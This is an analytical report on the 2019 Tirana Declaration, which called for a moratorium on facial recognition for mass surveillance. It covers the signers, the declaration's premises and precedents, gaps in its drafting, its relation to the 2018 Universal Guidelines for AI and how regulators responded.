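# The Public Voice's 2019 Tirana Declaration for a Moratorium on Facial Recognition

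## What is the Tirana declaration, and who was behind it?

The Tirana declaration is a short statement from October 2019 in which civil society groups and individual experts called for a moratorium on facial recognition for mass surveillance. The Public Voice, a coalition that brings the views of non-governmental groups to international meetings on privacy and technology, published it in Tirana, Albania, during the yearly conference of the world's data protection authorities. Its full title is "Declaration: A Moratorium on Facial Recognition Technology for Mass Surveillance". The Public Voice's *Declaration* (2019) urged countries to suspend further deployment until legal rules, technical standards and ethical guidelines were in place, and to review existing systems and study the risks.

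### Facial recognition and the idea of a moratorium

The Congressional Research Service, in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), describes facial recognition as a biometric technology for identifying or verifying a person by measurable features of the face. Verification, also called authentication or one-to-one matching, checks whether a person's face matches one stored image, as when a phone's owner unlocks it. Identification, or one-to-many matching, compares a face with a gallery of many stored faces, without any prior claim about who the person is. A street camera can therefore be used to identify passers-by who did not ask to be checked and may not notice, provided their pictures are in the gallery.

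The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Washington research and advocacy group that organises The Public Voice, argued in a statement to the US House Committee on Homeland Security that one-to-one matching needs no massive database, does not require the operator to keep the image, and can run on a machine with no connection to the cloud (EPIC, 2020). EPIC added that such a system "virtually eliminates" the risk of a data breach. That is true only of systems designed this way, because an operator can also run one-to-one checks against a central database of faces. Amnesty International (2021), writing with more than 170 organisations, also treated one-to-many matching as the main danger, though not the only one.

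The signers acknowledged that some techniques benefit the people they authenticate, and they asked for a moratorium on facial recognition "that enables mass surveillance". The declaration does not define mass surveillance, which ordinarily means monitoring whole populations or public places rather than particular suspects.

The Tirana declaration calls for a moratorium. Unlike a ban, which has no built-in end, a moratorium can end once governments meet stated conditions. Here, the signers named the rules that countries should adopt before they deploy facial recognition any further.

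### The organisers and the conference

EPIC dates from 1994. Its president in 2019, Marc Rotenberg, also taught at Georgetown Law and had co-written a textbook on privacy law. There was little separation between EPIC and the coalition. The ICDPPC's *Conference Programme* (2019) lists Rotenberg as "CEO, EPIC Public Voice", and Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group that signed the declaration, told its readers that EPIC had published it.

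The Public Voice coalition regularly met alongside the annual conference of privacy commissioners. Its goals for the 2009 event in Madrid were to promote civil society participation in decisions about privacy and to coordinate the work of non-governmental groups in bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. In 2018, it released its Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence at the commissioners' conference in Brussels.

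The regulators are data protection authorities, the public bodies that supervise how companies and governments handle personal data. Until late 2019 their conference was called the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners (ICDPPC), and it had more than 120 members. In Tirana the members renamed it the Global Privacy Assembly. The conference has two parts. Only accredited members and observers attend the closed session, where the authorities adopt resolutions. These are not law, but they show governments and companies what positions the regulators are likely to take. The open session also admits companies, academics, journalists and civil society. Campaigners can speak to the commissioners there but cannot submit a text for them to vote on.

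### The 2009 Madrid Declaration

Ten years before Rotenberg made the Tirana request, EPIC (2009) announced an earlier version at the Madrid event, where civil society groups released a declaration on global privacy standards on 3 November 2009. The Public Voice's *The Madrid Privacy Declaration* has ten points, mostly about ordinary data protection law. The signers urged countries to ratify the Council of Europe's Convention 108, a binding treaty on data protection, to set up independent authorities, and to ensure that people are told promptly when their data is improperly disclosed.

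In the ninth point, the signers went further and called for a moratorium on developing or implementing "new systems of mass surveillance". Their examples were facial recognition and other biometric identifiers, scanners that image the whole body, and embedded RFID tags (small chips that a radio reader can detect). The moratorium was subject to a full and transparent evaluation by independent authorities and to democratic debate.

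An attendee writing in DETECTER's *Conference News* (2009) thought the moratorium was perhaps the most controversial part of the document. Even so, the declaration had more than 100 civil society supporters by the time of the commissioners' meeting, according to a note on The Public Voice's *Madrid Privacy Declaration* (2009). EDRi's (European Digital Rights) *Declaration on Global Privacy Standards* reports that three officials on the final panel also openly supported it: Jennifer Stoddart, Canada's privacy commissioner; Jacob Kohnstamm, vice-chairman of the EU regulators' joint working group; and Rafael García Gozalo of the Spanish authority. But the declaration had ten points, so their support does not show that any of them wanted to halt facial recognition.

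The Tirana signers described the 2009 Madrid request as a moratorium on facial recognition, but the Madrid signers had asked for one on new mass surveillance systems in general and had named facial recognition as an example. The Madrid request covered development as well as use, while the Tirana signers asked countries to suspend only further deployment. They also set more demanding conditions for ending the moratorium. An evaluation and a debate could have satisfied the Madrid signers, but the Tirana signers wanted legal rules, technical standards and ethical guidelines first.

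### The week in Tirana

The declaration carries a month but no day. Other records from the week make it possible to place it more exactly.

The conference ran from 21 to 24 October 2019 and drew more than 700 delegates. The authorities met in closed session on 21 and 22 October. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Convergence and Connectivity*, the official conference report, lists six resolutions from those two days, none of them about facial recognition. They covered subjects such as violent extremist content on social media and human error in data breaches.

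The call was open for signature by the second day of the closed session. On 22 October, Bruce Schneier (2019) wrote on his security blog, in *Public Voice Launches Petition for an International Moratorium on Using Facial Recognition*, that individuals and organisations could sign and that he had signed himself. Homo Digitalis (2019) announced its signature the same day.

Rotenberg spoke on 23 October, the first day of the open session. The closed session had ended, so the commissioners could no longer adopt a resolution in response at that meeting. He was listed in the programme for the "topic commentary" on the opening panel, which was about whether data protection laws around the world are converging. He had no session on facial recognition to speak in. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, moderated the panel, and the speakers came from the Tunisian, Uruguayan, Hong Kong and Japanese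 authorities, the European Commission and the Council of Europe.

According to the Global Privacy Assembly's summary, much of the commentary kept to the panel's subject. Rotenberg stressed enforcement of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and wanted more countries to ratify the Council of Europe's convention. He then asked the audience whether "we" would stop technologies of mass surveillance or "simply regulate their use". He also asked whether we would let surveillance capitalism, meaning business built on collecting data about people's behaviour, capture more of the information economy, or establish rules to protect the dignity and autonomy of the individual.

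The first question set stopping against regulating. The declaration combines the two, since countries were to stop until they had regulated.

According to the official report, after the questions Rotenberg advocated a moratorium on facial recognition technology, a moratorium on mass surveillance, and study of the biases embedded in the use of facial recognition. The signers had asked for a single, narrower moratorium on facial recognition for mass surveillance. It is unclear whether the broader wording was Rotenberg's or the report writer's, and the passage does not mention the declaration.

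The organisers are the source for the link between the speech and the document. EPIC, in *Civil Society Urges Global Moratorium on Facial Recognition* (2019), reported on the same day that Rotenberg had "presented a declaration from civil society", told the commissioners that opposition to the technology was growing around the world, and urged them to act. The two accounts are compatible, because a summary can easily leave out a document's name. CSISAC's *Civil Society Urges Global Moratorium on Facial Recognition* (2019) is not independent confirmation, because it repeated EPIC's notice almost word for word. CSISAC represents civil society groups at the OECD, and EPIC was a member and Rotenberg sat on its steering committee.

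Facial recognition came up again on 24 October. Julie Brill, Microsoft's deputy general counsel, told the closing panel that the company relied on internal ethics boards, where engineers, lawyers and senior executives examined individual projects.

### Who signed, and how many

The Public Voice collected signatures on an endorsement page, which EPIC later cited as the source for its totals. Some of the names appear in signers' own announcements and in EPIC's notices. Homo Digitalis listed London-based Privacy International, the German group Digitalcourage, the international digital rights organisation Access Now, and the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against bias in automated systems. EPIC's *Reason Magazine* (2023), a notice quoting an article in that magazine, also names the US groups Electronic Frontier Foundation, Fight for the Future, Restore the Fourth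 and EPIC itself. Individuals also signed, including Schneier.

These are mostly privacy and digital rights groups, and they come from Europe and North America or work internationally. None is a government, data protection authority or technology company. EPIC reported signers from dozens of countries, but its notices don't break them down by country, so they don't show how much support came from outside Europe and North America.

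Almost all the published totals also come from the organisers. EPIC gave the first on the day of Rotenberg's speech and a higher one on its campaign page, *Ban Face Surveillance*, in a version whose latest news item dates from 16 January 2020. Later that month EPIC (2020) raised the figure again, in a notice about its appeal to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US federal watchdog. Rotenberg gave the October 2020 total in *Privacy Commissioners Adopt Resolutions on AI, Facial Recognition*, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a new research group he directed by then. EPIC returned to the subject a month later in *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020), a notice about a European campaign. The magazine *Reason* supplied the last figure.

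| Date of the count | Organisations | Individuals | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2019 | more than 60 | "many leading experts" | 30 | EPIC |
| About January 2020 | more than 90 | hundreds | not given | EPIC, campaign page |
| 27 January 2020 | over 100 | several hundred | over 40 | EPIC |
| October 2020 | more than 100 | 1,200 | not given | Rotenberg, for CAIDP |
| 13 November 2020 | over 100 | "many leading experts" | more than 30 | EPIC |
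| March 2023 | more than 110 | not given | not given | *Reason*, quoted by EPIC |

The totals rise, but EPIC was careless about their dates. It wrote on the campaign page that more than 90 groups had joined in October 2019, but told the House committee in February 2020 that more than 100 had joined that month. EPIC probably attached the month of the launch to whatever the total was at the time of writing, though dozens of groups may have signed in the last week of October. The number of countries also drops between January and November 2020, most likely because someone reused an old line. The figures are best treated as rough minimums.

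Even so, they suggest that most of the organisations signed within about three months and that few joined in the next three years. The number of individual signatories grew for longer. EPIC and Rotenberg called these people experts, but the notices give no criteria for that label, and Schneier had invited every reader of his blog to sign. Some of the 1,200 may have been members of the public.

Signers committed to very little. The text opens with "We the undersigned call for a moratorium", and all its demands are addressed to countries. Signers did not promise to stop using or buying facial recognition, to campaign, or to pay anything. Schneier treated his signature as a way to register dissent.

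The signers endorsed a suspension with conditions attached. Homo Digitalis explained to its readers that, under the declaration, states should suspend the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance and adopt rules under which they could later develop and use it with respect for privacy and without discrimination. EPIC described the declaration less precisely. On its *Ban Face Surveillance* page, it called for a moratorium, declared its own support for a ban, and said the groups that had signed in Tirana had joined a "petition for a ban". Some of those groups may well have wanted a ban, but the text they signed did not call for one.

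## What does the declaration ask for, and how does it argue?

The declaration is about a page long and has no footnotes. It opens with the call for a moratorium, followed by the reasons for it, three recent precedents and four demands. The best guide to the evidence behind those reasons is the statement that EPIC (2020) sent to the House Committee on Homeland Security the following February, with the declaration attached.

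### The premises

The signers first claim that facial recognition has grown from niche systems into "a powerful integrated network capable of mass surveillance and political control". In 2019 this was truer of some countries than of others. EPIC's main example was China, where the government had built a massive system and used facial recognition to track the Uighurs, a largely Muslim minority. In the United States, EPIC mostly listed separate systems with separate owners, such as schools, shops, sports venues and the border agency, which checked faces at 17 airports. But EPIC also said that the Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport security checks, planned to build on the border agency's system and share biometric data as widely as possible. EPIC wrote only that such projects were pushing the country "towards" a similar infrastructure, while the declaration claims that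 an integrated network already exists.

A second premise is that facial recognition, unlike other biometric technology, can scrutinise entire urban areas and capture the identities of tens or hundreds of thousands of people "at any one time". The declaration gives no source for this. The closest figure in EPIC's statement is 500,000 face scans in one month in China, from a *New York Times* headline. One person can account for many scans, so that number does not establish the claim. The contrast with other biometrics holds for fingerprints, which usually require the person's cooperation. It is weaker for gait, which Amnesty International listed in 2021 alongside the face as a means of tracking people.

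The signers also wrote that the technology "tends to be invisible or at best, opaque". This is a fair generalisation about cameras in public places, because a passer-by cannot tell whether a camera is connected to face-matching software. The signers called the result "identification asymmetry", a phrase the coalition had also used in its 2018 AI guidelines. But some systems are quite open, such as the Swedish school trial that the signers cite, where the pupils and their parents knew about the camera.

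The declaration's least supported premise is that facial recognition enables "semi-autonomous processes that minimize the roles of humans in decision making", for which it gives no example. An automatic gate that opens when two images match would be one, but in a police search an officer usually still decides what to do with the result. Later cases suggest that the officer's judgment may not be much protection. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2023), a proposal on police body cameras, reports that police had wrongly arrested at least four Black men because of facial recognition "errors and misuse".

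The claim that operators take images with "forced consent or without consent at all" had better evidence in 2019. China had begun to require a face scan from anyone registering a new mobile number, and the Swedish regulator had just ruled that pupils could not freely consent to face checks at school. For images taken with no consent, EPIC pointed to companies that trained their algorithms on millions of photographs scraped from the web, citing a *New York Times* article from January 2020, three months after the declaration.

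### The evidence on bias

The signers noted "with alarm" recent reports of bias. The California Legislature had already found, in *Assembly Bill No. 1215* (2019), that facial recognition had repeatedly misidentified women, young people and people of colour.

The best-known study, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in December 2019, came too late for the signers to use. It reported that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. Those ratios came from one-to-one tests, where a false match lets the wrong person through. In a one-to-many search, a false match can lead the police to an innocent person. NIST also found large differences between algorithms, so the result does not apply to every product.

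The best algorithms have become much more accurate since then, but the problem persists. In an analysis written after January 2023, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the technology "far from perfect" and cited recent studies of weaknesses in many systems. Campaigners have also kept using the older figures. Biometric Update's *The multi-national push to ban facial recognition in public spaces* reports that 32 civil rights groups cited NIST's 2019 results when they lobbied New York City's council.

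More accurate facial recognition would answer only some of the signers' objections, and it would make their concern about surveillance more serious. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, told Fortune (2019) that his biggest worry was "that it'll get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance".

### The precedents

The signers cited a Swedish decision, a California law and bans in several US cities as evidence of "growing awareness of the need for a moratorium". They overstated the scope of the Swedish decision and the city bans.

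The Tirana Declaration states that Sweden's data protection authority had "prohibited the use of facial recognition in schools". The decision, Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), concerns a single school board in the municipality of Skellefteå. For three weeks, a camera filmed 22 pupils as they entered a classroom, and software compared their faces with pictures the school had already registered. Taking attendance by hand took ten minutes of each lesson, and the board estimated that the system would save 17,280 hours a year at that school. The board kept the data on an offline computer in a locked cupboard. Parents had given explicit consent, and pupils could opt out.

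The regulator still found the trial unlawful. Pupils depend on their school for grades and student aid, so their consent was not free, and the method was too intrusive for taking attendance. The board had also failed to carry out an adequate impact assessment. The regulator fined the board 200,000 kronor (about 20,000 euros) and warned that further use would probably break the law. IMY's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019), a summary published under the regulator's present name, confirms that this was its first fine.

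An appeal court in Stockholm upheld the decision in June 2021, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021), though a further appeal was possible. The fine and the warning have no expiry date and do not bind other schools, but the reasoning about consent would apply to many of them. The case does not support a moratorium well, because checking 22 pupils in one classroom is not mass surveillance and the regulator could act against it under existing law.

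The signers described California's law accurately, but it had not yet taken effect. The governor approved it on 8 October 2019, and it applied from 1 January 2020. It barred police from using facial recognition on body cameras or on the footage those cameras collected, and from asking another agency to do so for them. Anyone could ask a court to stop a violation. The law did not cover fixed street cameras or photographs from other sources.

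The law expired on 1 January 2023, the end date legislators had set. A bill on the same subject had failed in 2022, according to *Keep Facial Recognition Off Police Body Cameras (SB 1038)* (2022) by ACLU California Action, the American Civil Liberties Union's lobbying group in the state. A 2023 bill would have restored the prohibition until 2034, which an amendment shortened to 2027. Its sponsors credited the old law with ending a programme in the San Diego area that had led to no arrests or prosecutions in seven years. The California Legislature's record shows that the bill went to the inactive file in September 2023 at one senator's request, and ACLU California Action's *The Freedom from Surveillance Act (AB 1034)* (2024) lists it as dead.

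Supporters of police use were also unable to pass legislation. Cramer-Mowder and Cagle (2024), in *Once Again, California Refused to Endorse Face Surveillance*, report that a bill to authorise government use failed in August 2024, the third such defeat in five years. The prohibition that the signers cited has been out of force since 2023, and the legislature did not replace it with general rules that year or the next.

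San Francisco was the first of the cities to ban facial recognition, in May 2019. Somerville in Massachusetts and Oakland in California followed that summer. The City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019), which proposed a similar ban, was on the council's agenda a week before the declaration. San Francisco's ban applies only to city departments, although the signers wrote that these cities had "banned the use of facial recognition systems". Shops, landlords and residents can still use the technology, and the ban does not cover federally regulated facilities at the airport.

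San Francisco's ban has no end date and was still in force in 2026, when the city's police department described it on its website as a ban "with limited exceptions". In March 2024 voters loosened the surrounding rules by passing Proposition E, which lets the police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for approval. The proposition left the facial recognition clause in place.

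Local critics doubt that the clause still achieves much. *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026), on the San Francisco news site 48 Hills, describes the ban as "undercut into ineffectuality" and criticizes private businesses for expanding surveillance too. An earlier 48 Hills article, *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025), reported on a proposal to weaken the wider surveillance law. Sturm's *How SF Went From Restricting Police Surveillance to Expanding It* (2026) also describes a reversal in the city's policy.

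### The four demands

The signers urged countries to:

1. suspend further deployment of facial recognition for mass surveillance;
2. check, for every existing system, whether the operator obtained its personal data lawfully, and destroy any data that it did not;
3. research bias, privacy, risk and cyber vulnerability, as well as the ethical, legal and social implications;
4. establish the legal rules, technical standards and ethical guidelines needed to protect fundamental rights before further deployment.

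Only the first demand mentions mass surveillance. The second covers every system, including those already running, but what it requires depends on local law. Where a country has no data protection law, a company that scraped photographs from the web may have done so lawfully, and would then not have to destroy them. The demand also covers only data, so a company could delete the photographs and keep the algorithm it had trained on them.

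The signers did not say who should carry out the research or what findings would count against deployment. They also did not make the research an explicit condition for ending the suspension. Only the rules in the fourth demand have to come "before further deployment", so a government could write its rules and resume deployment before the research is finished.

The fourth demand also refers to further deployment of "this technology", which probably means facial recognition for mass surveillance, as in the title and the first demand. But it could mean facial recognition in general, in which case countries would have to write rules before they allowed any new system, however harmless.

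### Gaps in the drafting

The Tirana Declaration opens by calling for a moratorium on "the use" of facial recognition, but its first demand asks countries to suspend only its "further deployment". A moratorium on use would require a city to switch off the cameras it already runs, while a suspension of further deployment would let it keep them running but add no more. The city might even be free to add names to an existing watchlist, since the declaration does not define "further deployment".

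Supporters read the declaration both as a moratorium on use and as a moratorium only on further deployment. Schneier described a moratorium on "using" the technology, and Homo Digitalis also wrote of suspending its use. EPIC's notice of 23 October 2019 referred only to "further deployment". In their statement to the House committee, Rotenberg and two colleagues began by asking for a halt to the Department of Homeland Security's "use" of face surveillance and ended by asking for a ban on its "further deployment". The narrower reading is safer because it follows the demands, which set out what governments should do. On that reading, the declaration is weaker in this respect than the California and San Francisco laws it cites, which prohibited use.

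The lack of a definition of mass surveillance matters more because the declaration uses two different tests. The opening sentence is about technology that "enables" mass surveillance, which depends on what a system can do. The first demand is about deployment "for" mass surveillance, which depends on what the operator intends. If a city installed cameras that could identify everyone in a square but said it meant only to find missing children, the cameras would meet the first test and arguably fail the second.

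The signers also did not say who should decide when the moratorium ends. Each government would judge whether its own rules were good enough to "safeguard fundamental rights", and a government that wanted to resume facial recognition could pass a weak law and declare the condition met. California's legislators avoided that problem by setting an end date, but their ban expired with no rules to replace it.

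EPIC used the word "ban" on its campaign page, and the word also appears in the declaration's web address, which adds to the confusion. The declaration's text uses the word only to describe what US cities had done.

### Four systems

Applying the first demand to some common systems shows how much depends on these gaps.

| System | Type of matching | Does the first demand apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone | One-to-one | No |
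| Passport gate | Usually one-to-one | Probably not, depending on the design |
| Police search of stored photographs | One-to-many | Unclear |
| Live street cameras with a watchlist | One-to-many | Yes, for new deployments |

Phone unlocking is the easiest case. The signers acknowledged authentication "for the benefit of the user", and EPIC wrote that the iPhone's Face ID does not raise the same privacy issues because the user controls it and no government requires it. San Francisco's lawmakers had to address phones more explicitly because their definition of facial recognition includes verifying identity. The city's code now lets departments keep devices whose built-in face recognition they cannot delete, provided they do not use it.

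A passport gate that compares a traveller with their passport photograph and then deletes the image also does one-to-one matching. But the traveller has less choice than a phone's owner, and the operator may instead keep or share the image. EPIC objected to the US airport programme on these grounds, citing vague opt-out procedures and few limits on what airlines could do with the data. The organisers evidently thought that border checks could become part of mass surveillance, but the declaration does not specify at what point that happens.

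Police searches are the hardest use to classify as mass surveillance or not. A detective who compares a still from a shop camera with stored photographs is looking for one suspect, which is not mass surveillance in the ordinary sense. But the software compares that still with everyone in the gallery, which may include millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything. The Tirana Declaration lists "policing functions" among the growing uses of the technology without specifying which it opposes. If the police or their supplier had obtained the photographs unlawfully, the second demand would require destroying them whether or not the first applied.

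Live street cameras fit the signers' description best. Even if the police want to find only the people on a watchlist, the system has to scan every passer-by. Because the signers objected to the scanning of whole urban areas, a government could not easily answer them by calling this targeted surveillance, even if the software immediately deleted the faces that did not match. Under the first demand, however, a city could keep using cameras it had installed before October 2019.

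## How does it relate to the 2018 bans on secret profiling and unitary scoring?

A year before the Tirana Declaration, The Public Voice called for two bans in its Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence (UGAI), one on secret profiling and one on general-purpose government scores. Neither ban mentions facial recognition, and the Tirana Declaration does not cite the UGAI. But the two documents share an organiser and several ideas, and Marc Rotenberg's later research group treated the UGAI as having already ruled out facial recognition for mass surveillance.

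### The guidelines and the two bans

The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, issued in Brussels on 23 October 2018, contains twelve principles. Two are rights: to know the basis of an AI decision about oneself, and to have a person make the final decision. Eight are obligations on matters such as fairness, accuracy and cybersecurity, and two are prohibitions. The coalition wanted governments to write the principles into national law and international agreements, but endorsing them created no legal duty.

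EPIC (2020) told a US Senate committee that more than 250 experts and 60 organisations had endorsed the UGAI. The list in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023) includes scientific societies, consumer groups, some companies and a senior regulator, Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Data Protection Supervisor. EPIC, Privacy International, Homo Digitalis and Bruce Schneier endorsed both the UGAI and the Tirana declaration.

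The ban on secret profiling reads in full: "No institution shall establish or maintain a secret profiling system." It applies to companies as well as public bodies. The ban on unitary scoring applies only to national governments, none of which "shall establish or maintain a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents".

The Public Voice explained in a memorandum that the ban on secret profiling follows from another of the twelve principles, the duty to tell the public which institution is responsible for an AI system. The drafters wanted that duty to reduce what they called "identification asymmetry", where a system's operator knows a great deal about people who may not know who the operator is. Secrecy makes the imbalance worse and prevents independent accountability, since a court or regulator cannot examine a system it does not know about.

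The drafters used "unitary score" to mean a single number that a government assigns to a person and uses for many purposes. They compared it with universal identifiers, which data protection laws often restrict because officials can use these identifiers to combine records from different parts of a person's life. They argued that a unitary score is worse because it also fixes "a predetermined outcome across multiple domains of human activity". Someone with a low score might be refused a loan, a school place and a travel permit because of conduct unrelated to any of them.

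The drafters accepted that companies might create such scores too, but thought competition and regulation could keep those in check. They saw "not even the possibility of counterbalance" to a government's score. That overstates the difference, because courts and elections can restrain a democratic government, while a private score that most landlords and lenders rely on can be very hard to escape. The argument is strongest for governments that control their own courts and regulators.

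### What changed from the draft

Both bans were broader in The Public Voice's draft dated 9 October 2018, two weeks before publication. The draft would have forbidden any institution to keep "a secret profile on an individual", which would seem to cover a confidential police file on a suspect. The published ban covers secret profiling systems, so it apparently allows a publicly known police database to hold files that their subjects have never seen.

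The draft also contained a "Prohibition on National Scoring", which would have stopped national governments from keeping any score on citizens or residents. Read literally, that would have ruled out a tax office's fraud-risk score and perhaps even national exam marks. The drafters solved the problem by adding "general-purpose".

Two other changes matter for facial recognition. The drafters removed a sentence that barred institutions from using data collected for AI processing for anything other than its original purpose. That sentence could have stopped an airport from collecting face images to check boarding passes and later giving them to the police. The drafters also added a duty to evaluate a system's purpose, benefits and risks before deploying it. According to the memorandum, a central aim is to decide whether the system should exist. If the evaluation reveals substantial risks, the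 memorandum says, "the project should not move forward".

### How strong is the connection?

The phrase "identification asymmetry" is the clearest trace of the UGAI in the Tirana declaration. It is unusual enough to suggest that some of the same people drafted both documents, but the documents use it to support different remedies. The UGAI, from 2018, called for disclosure, so that the public would know who runs a system. In Tirana, The Public Voice wrote that facial recognition "can amplify" the asymmetry because people often cannot see the technology, and asked for its suspension. Disclosure corrects only part of the imbalance, because a passer-by who reads the police department's name on a sign knows who runs the camera, but the camera can still identify them.

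The duty to evaluate is closer to the Tirana request, because it could also stop a project. The main difference is that the UGAI lets an institution evaluate its own system and go ahead if the result is acceptable, while the declaration calls for countries to suspend further deployment first and write the rules afterwards. The memorandum's examples of substantial risks are about public safety and cybersecurity, so an institution could argue that surveillance was not the kind of risk the drafters meant.

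The Tirana Declaration cites the 2009 Madrid Declaration as a precedent, which the UGAI memorandum also lists among its references. Oddly, it does not mention the UGAI, even though it asks countries to establish "ethical guidelines" before any further deployment and the coalition had published its own guidelines a year earlier. Naming the UGAI would have given governments a standard to meet, which the declaration lacks.

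EPIC and Rotenberg later connected the two subjects, but not consistently. In January 2020, less than three months after Tirana, they sent the Senate committee all twelve principles without mentioning facial recognition or the moratorium.

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2020) came closer that September. EPIC asked the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, to endorse binding obligations on federal agencies, including the bans on secret profiling and general-purpose scoring. In a footnote about its past work on automated decisions and the UGAI, EPIC listed its testimony for a facial recognition moratorium in Massachusetts, submitted on 22 October 2019, the day before Rotenberg spoke in Tirana (EPIC, 2019). But the footnote is weak evidence of a link, since it also lists comments from 2014, four years before the UGAI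 existed.

The most explicit statement of the relationship is in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020), a survey of national AI policies that Rotenberg edited. It says the UGAI establish "red lines" for the scoring of citizens, criminal sentencing and facial recognition for mass surveillance. This is inaccurate, because the UGAI ban general-purpose scoring by national governments but never mention facial recognition, and they mention criminal sentencing only as one of the areas that AI affects. The survey's further claim that efforts to prohibit face surveillance "reflect the spirit of the UGAI" is more defensible.

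They also rated 30 countries on their support for the UGAI and gave 13 of them partial credit, which they reserved for countries that had limited particular uses of AI. Sweden received no credit, despite the school decision that the Tirana signers had cited.

EPIC addressed scoring and facial recognition together in April 2021, when it commented on the European Union's planned AI law. According to two notices on its *AI and Human Rights* page, EPIC had called for prohibitions on "secret scoring, mass surveillance, and facial recognition". In one of the notices, EPIC also urged legislators to adopt the UGAI. The phrase "secret scoring" loosely combines the separate bans on secret profiling and unitary scoring.

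Later accounts mostly omit the Tirana Declaration. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) recalled the UGAI's prohibitions as early examples of limits on AI and argued that an impact assessment must allow for a "go/no go" outcome, but did not mention the declaration. When the Center for AI and Digital Policy campaigned for a ban on facial surveillance in 2022, it traced the campaign to its own survey research.

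The evidence therefore suggests that the declaration and the UGAI share an origin and an outlook. It does not show that the declaration was an application of the UGAI, because the organisers first interpreted the guidelines as covering facial recognition after the declaration was issued.

### An announced camera network

Suppose a city installs new cameras in its main square and compares every passing face with a police watchlist. It announces the system, puts up signs and names the department in charge.

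The ban on secret profiling does not clearly apply. The UGAI do not define profiling, and the city could argue that checking faces against a list is only identification. Even if this checking counts as profiling, the system is public. The people on the watchlist may not know they are on it. That might have breached the draft's ban on a secret profile, but the published ban is about secret systems.

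The ban on unitary scoring does not apply either. The software may calculate how closely two faces match, but that number serves one purpose and does not measure a person's general standing. The ban also covers only national governments, not cities.

The UGAI would still require the city to evaluate the risks before switching the cameras on, make sure that the matches were accurate and free of unfair bias, and leave the final determination to a person. A strict evaluation might well stop the project. But the city would be judging its own plan, and if it found the risks acceptable, neither prohibition would prevent it from going ahead.

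Suppose the city takes down the signs, denies that the system exists and records where each identified person has been. This is a secret profiling system on any ordinary reading, and the ban applies to the city as it would to a shopping centre. The city has also broken its duty to tell the public who is responsible for the system.

If the city instead keeps the cameras public but uses them to score residents, the ban on unitary scoring would not apply, because it binds only national governments. The city could lower people's scores for attending a protest and then use the scores to allocate housing and school places, which is the kind of system the memorandum warns about. If the national government took over the score, the ban would apply however openly the score operated. Even then, the government could comply by abolishing the score and keeping the cameras.

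| System | Ban on secret profiling | Ban on unitary scoring | Tirana request to suspend deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced cameras with a watchlist | Not clearly | No | Yes, if new |
| Hidden cameras that record people's movements | Yes | No | Yes, if new |
| Announced cameras used for a city's general score | Not clearly | No | Yes, if new |
| Announced cameras used for a national general score | Not clearly | Yes, for the score | Yes, if new |

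The Tirana request covers all four systems because it does not depend on secrecy or scoring. It still applies to a city that is open about its cameras. This broader scope is the declaration's main addition to the UGAI.

The UGAI can be stricter than the Tirana declaration on older systems. Institutions may not "establish or maintain" a secret profiling system, so a city that had installed hidden cameras in 2018 would have to stop using them for secret profiling. The suspension requested in Tirana would not apply to those cameras.

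### Permanent bans and a conditional suspension

The documents also differ in whom they address. A company that runs a secret profiling system violates the UGAI whatever its government does. The Tirana Declaration addressed only countries, so a company would have to stop deploying facial recognition only if a government told it to. This was practical for a moratorium, since a government can enforce one against every company at once, but it gave companies no responsibility of their own.

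The UGAI prohibitions have no end date and no exceptions. The UGAI uses the word "institution" rather than "organization" to stress that the obligations are permanent. The Tirana suspension, by contrast, ends once a country adopts adequate rules. One likely reason for the difference is that the Tirana signers saw some good uses for facial recognition, whereas the UGAI does not suggest that any secret profiling system could be acceptable.

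A country that followed both documents could resume facial recognition after adopting rules for it, but still could not use it for secret profiling or to produce a national score. Neither document sets out this combination, and a government could accept one without the other.

The UGAI bans practices, while the Tirana Declaration singles out a technology. A technology is easier to recognise, because an inspector can usually establish whether a camera system matches faces, while people may disagree about whether it profiles anyone. But a ban on a practice is harder to avoid by changing equipment. If a city replaced face matching with software that recognises people by their walk, the Tirana request would no longer apply, but secretly profiling people with that software would still violate the UGAI.

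## How did regulators, campaigners and opponents respond?

The privacy commissioners took up facial recognition a year after the Tirana conference. They wrote principles for its use instead of asking governments to suspend it. By 2021, however, many campaigners had come to want a permanent ban.

### The commissioners

None of the resolutions the commissioners had adopted before Rotenberg spoke in 2019 was about facial recognition. In the closest one, they called on governments to reaffirm their commitment to privacy as a fundamental human right. The Global Privacy Assembly's official report summarises Rotenberg's remarks but records no reply from any commissioner.

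In October 2020, the British and Australian regulators sponsored the first resolution on the subject, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolution on Facial Recognition Technology* (2020). Albania's commissioner, who had hosted the Tirana conference, was one of the co-sponsors. The Assembly's commissioners shared many of the Tirana signers' concerns. They warned of widespread surveillance, biased results, and databases that companies compile from social media without people's knowledge. They also raised a concern that had arisen since Tirana, the use of live cameras to catch people breaking COVID-19 quarantine.

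But they began by acknowledging that facial recognition could benefit "security and public safety", whereas the Tirana signers had acknowledged only the benefits of authentication. They did not mention the declaration, noting only that civil society, among others, had expressed concern.

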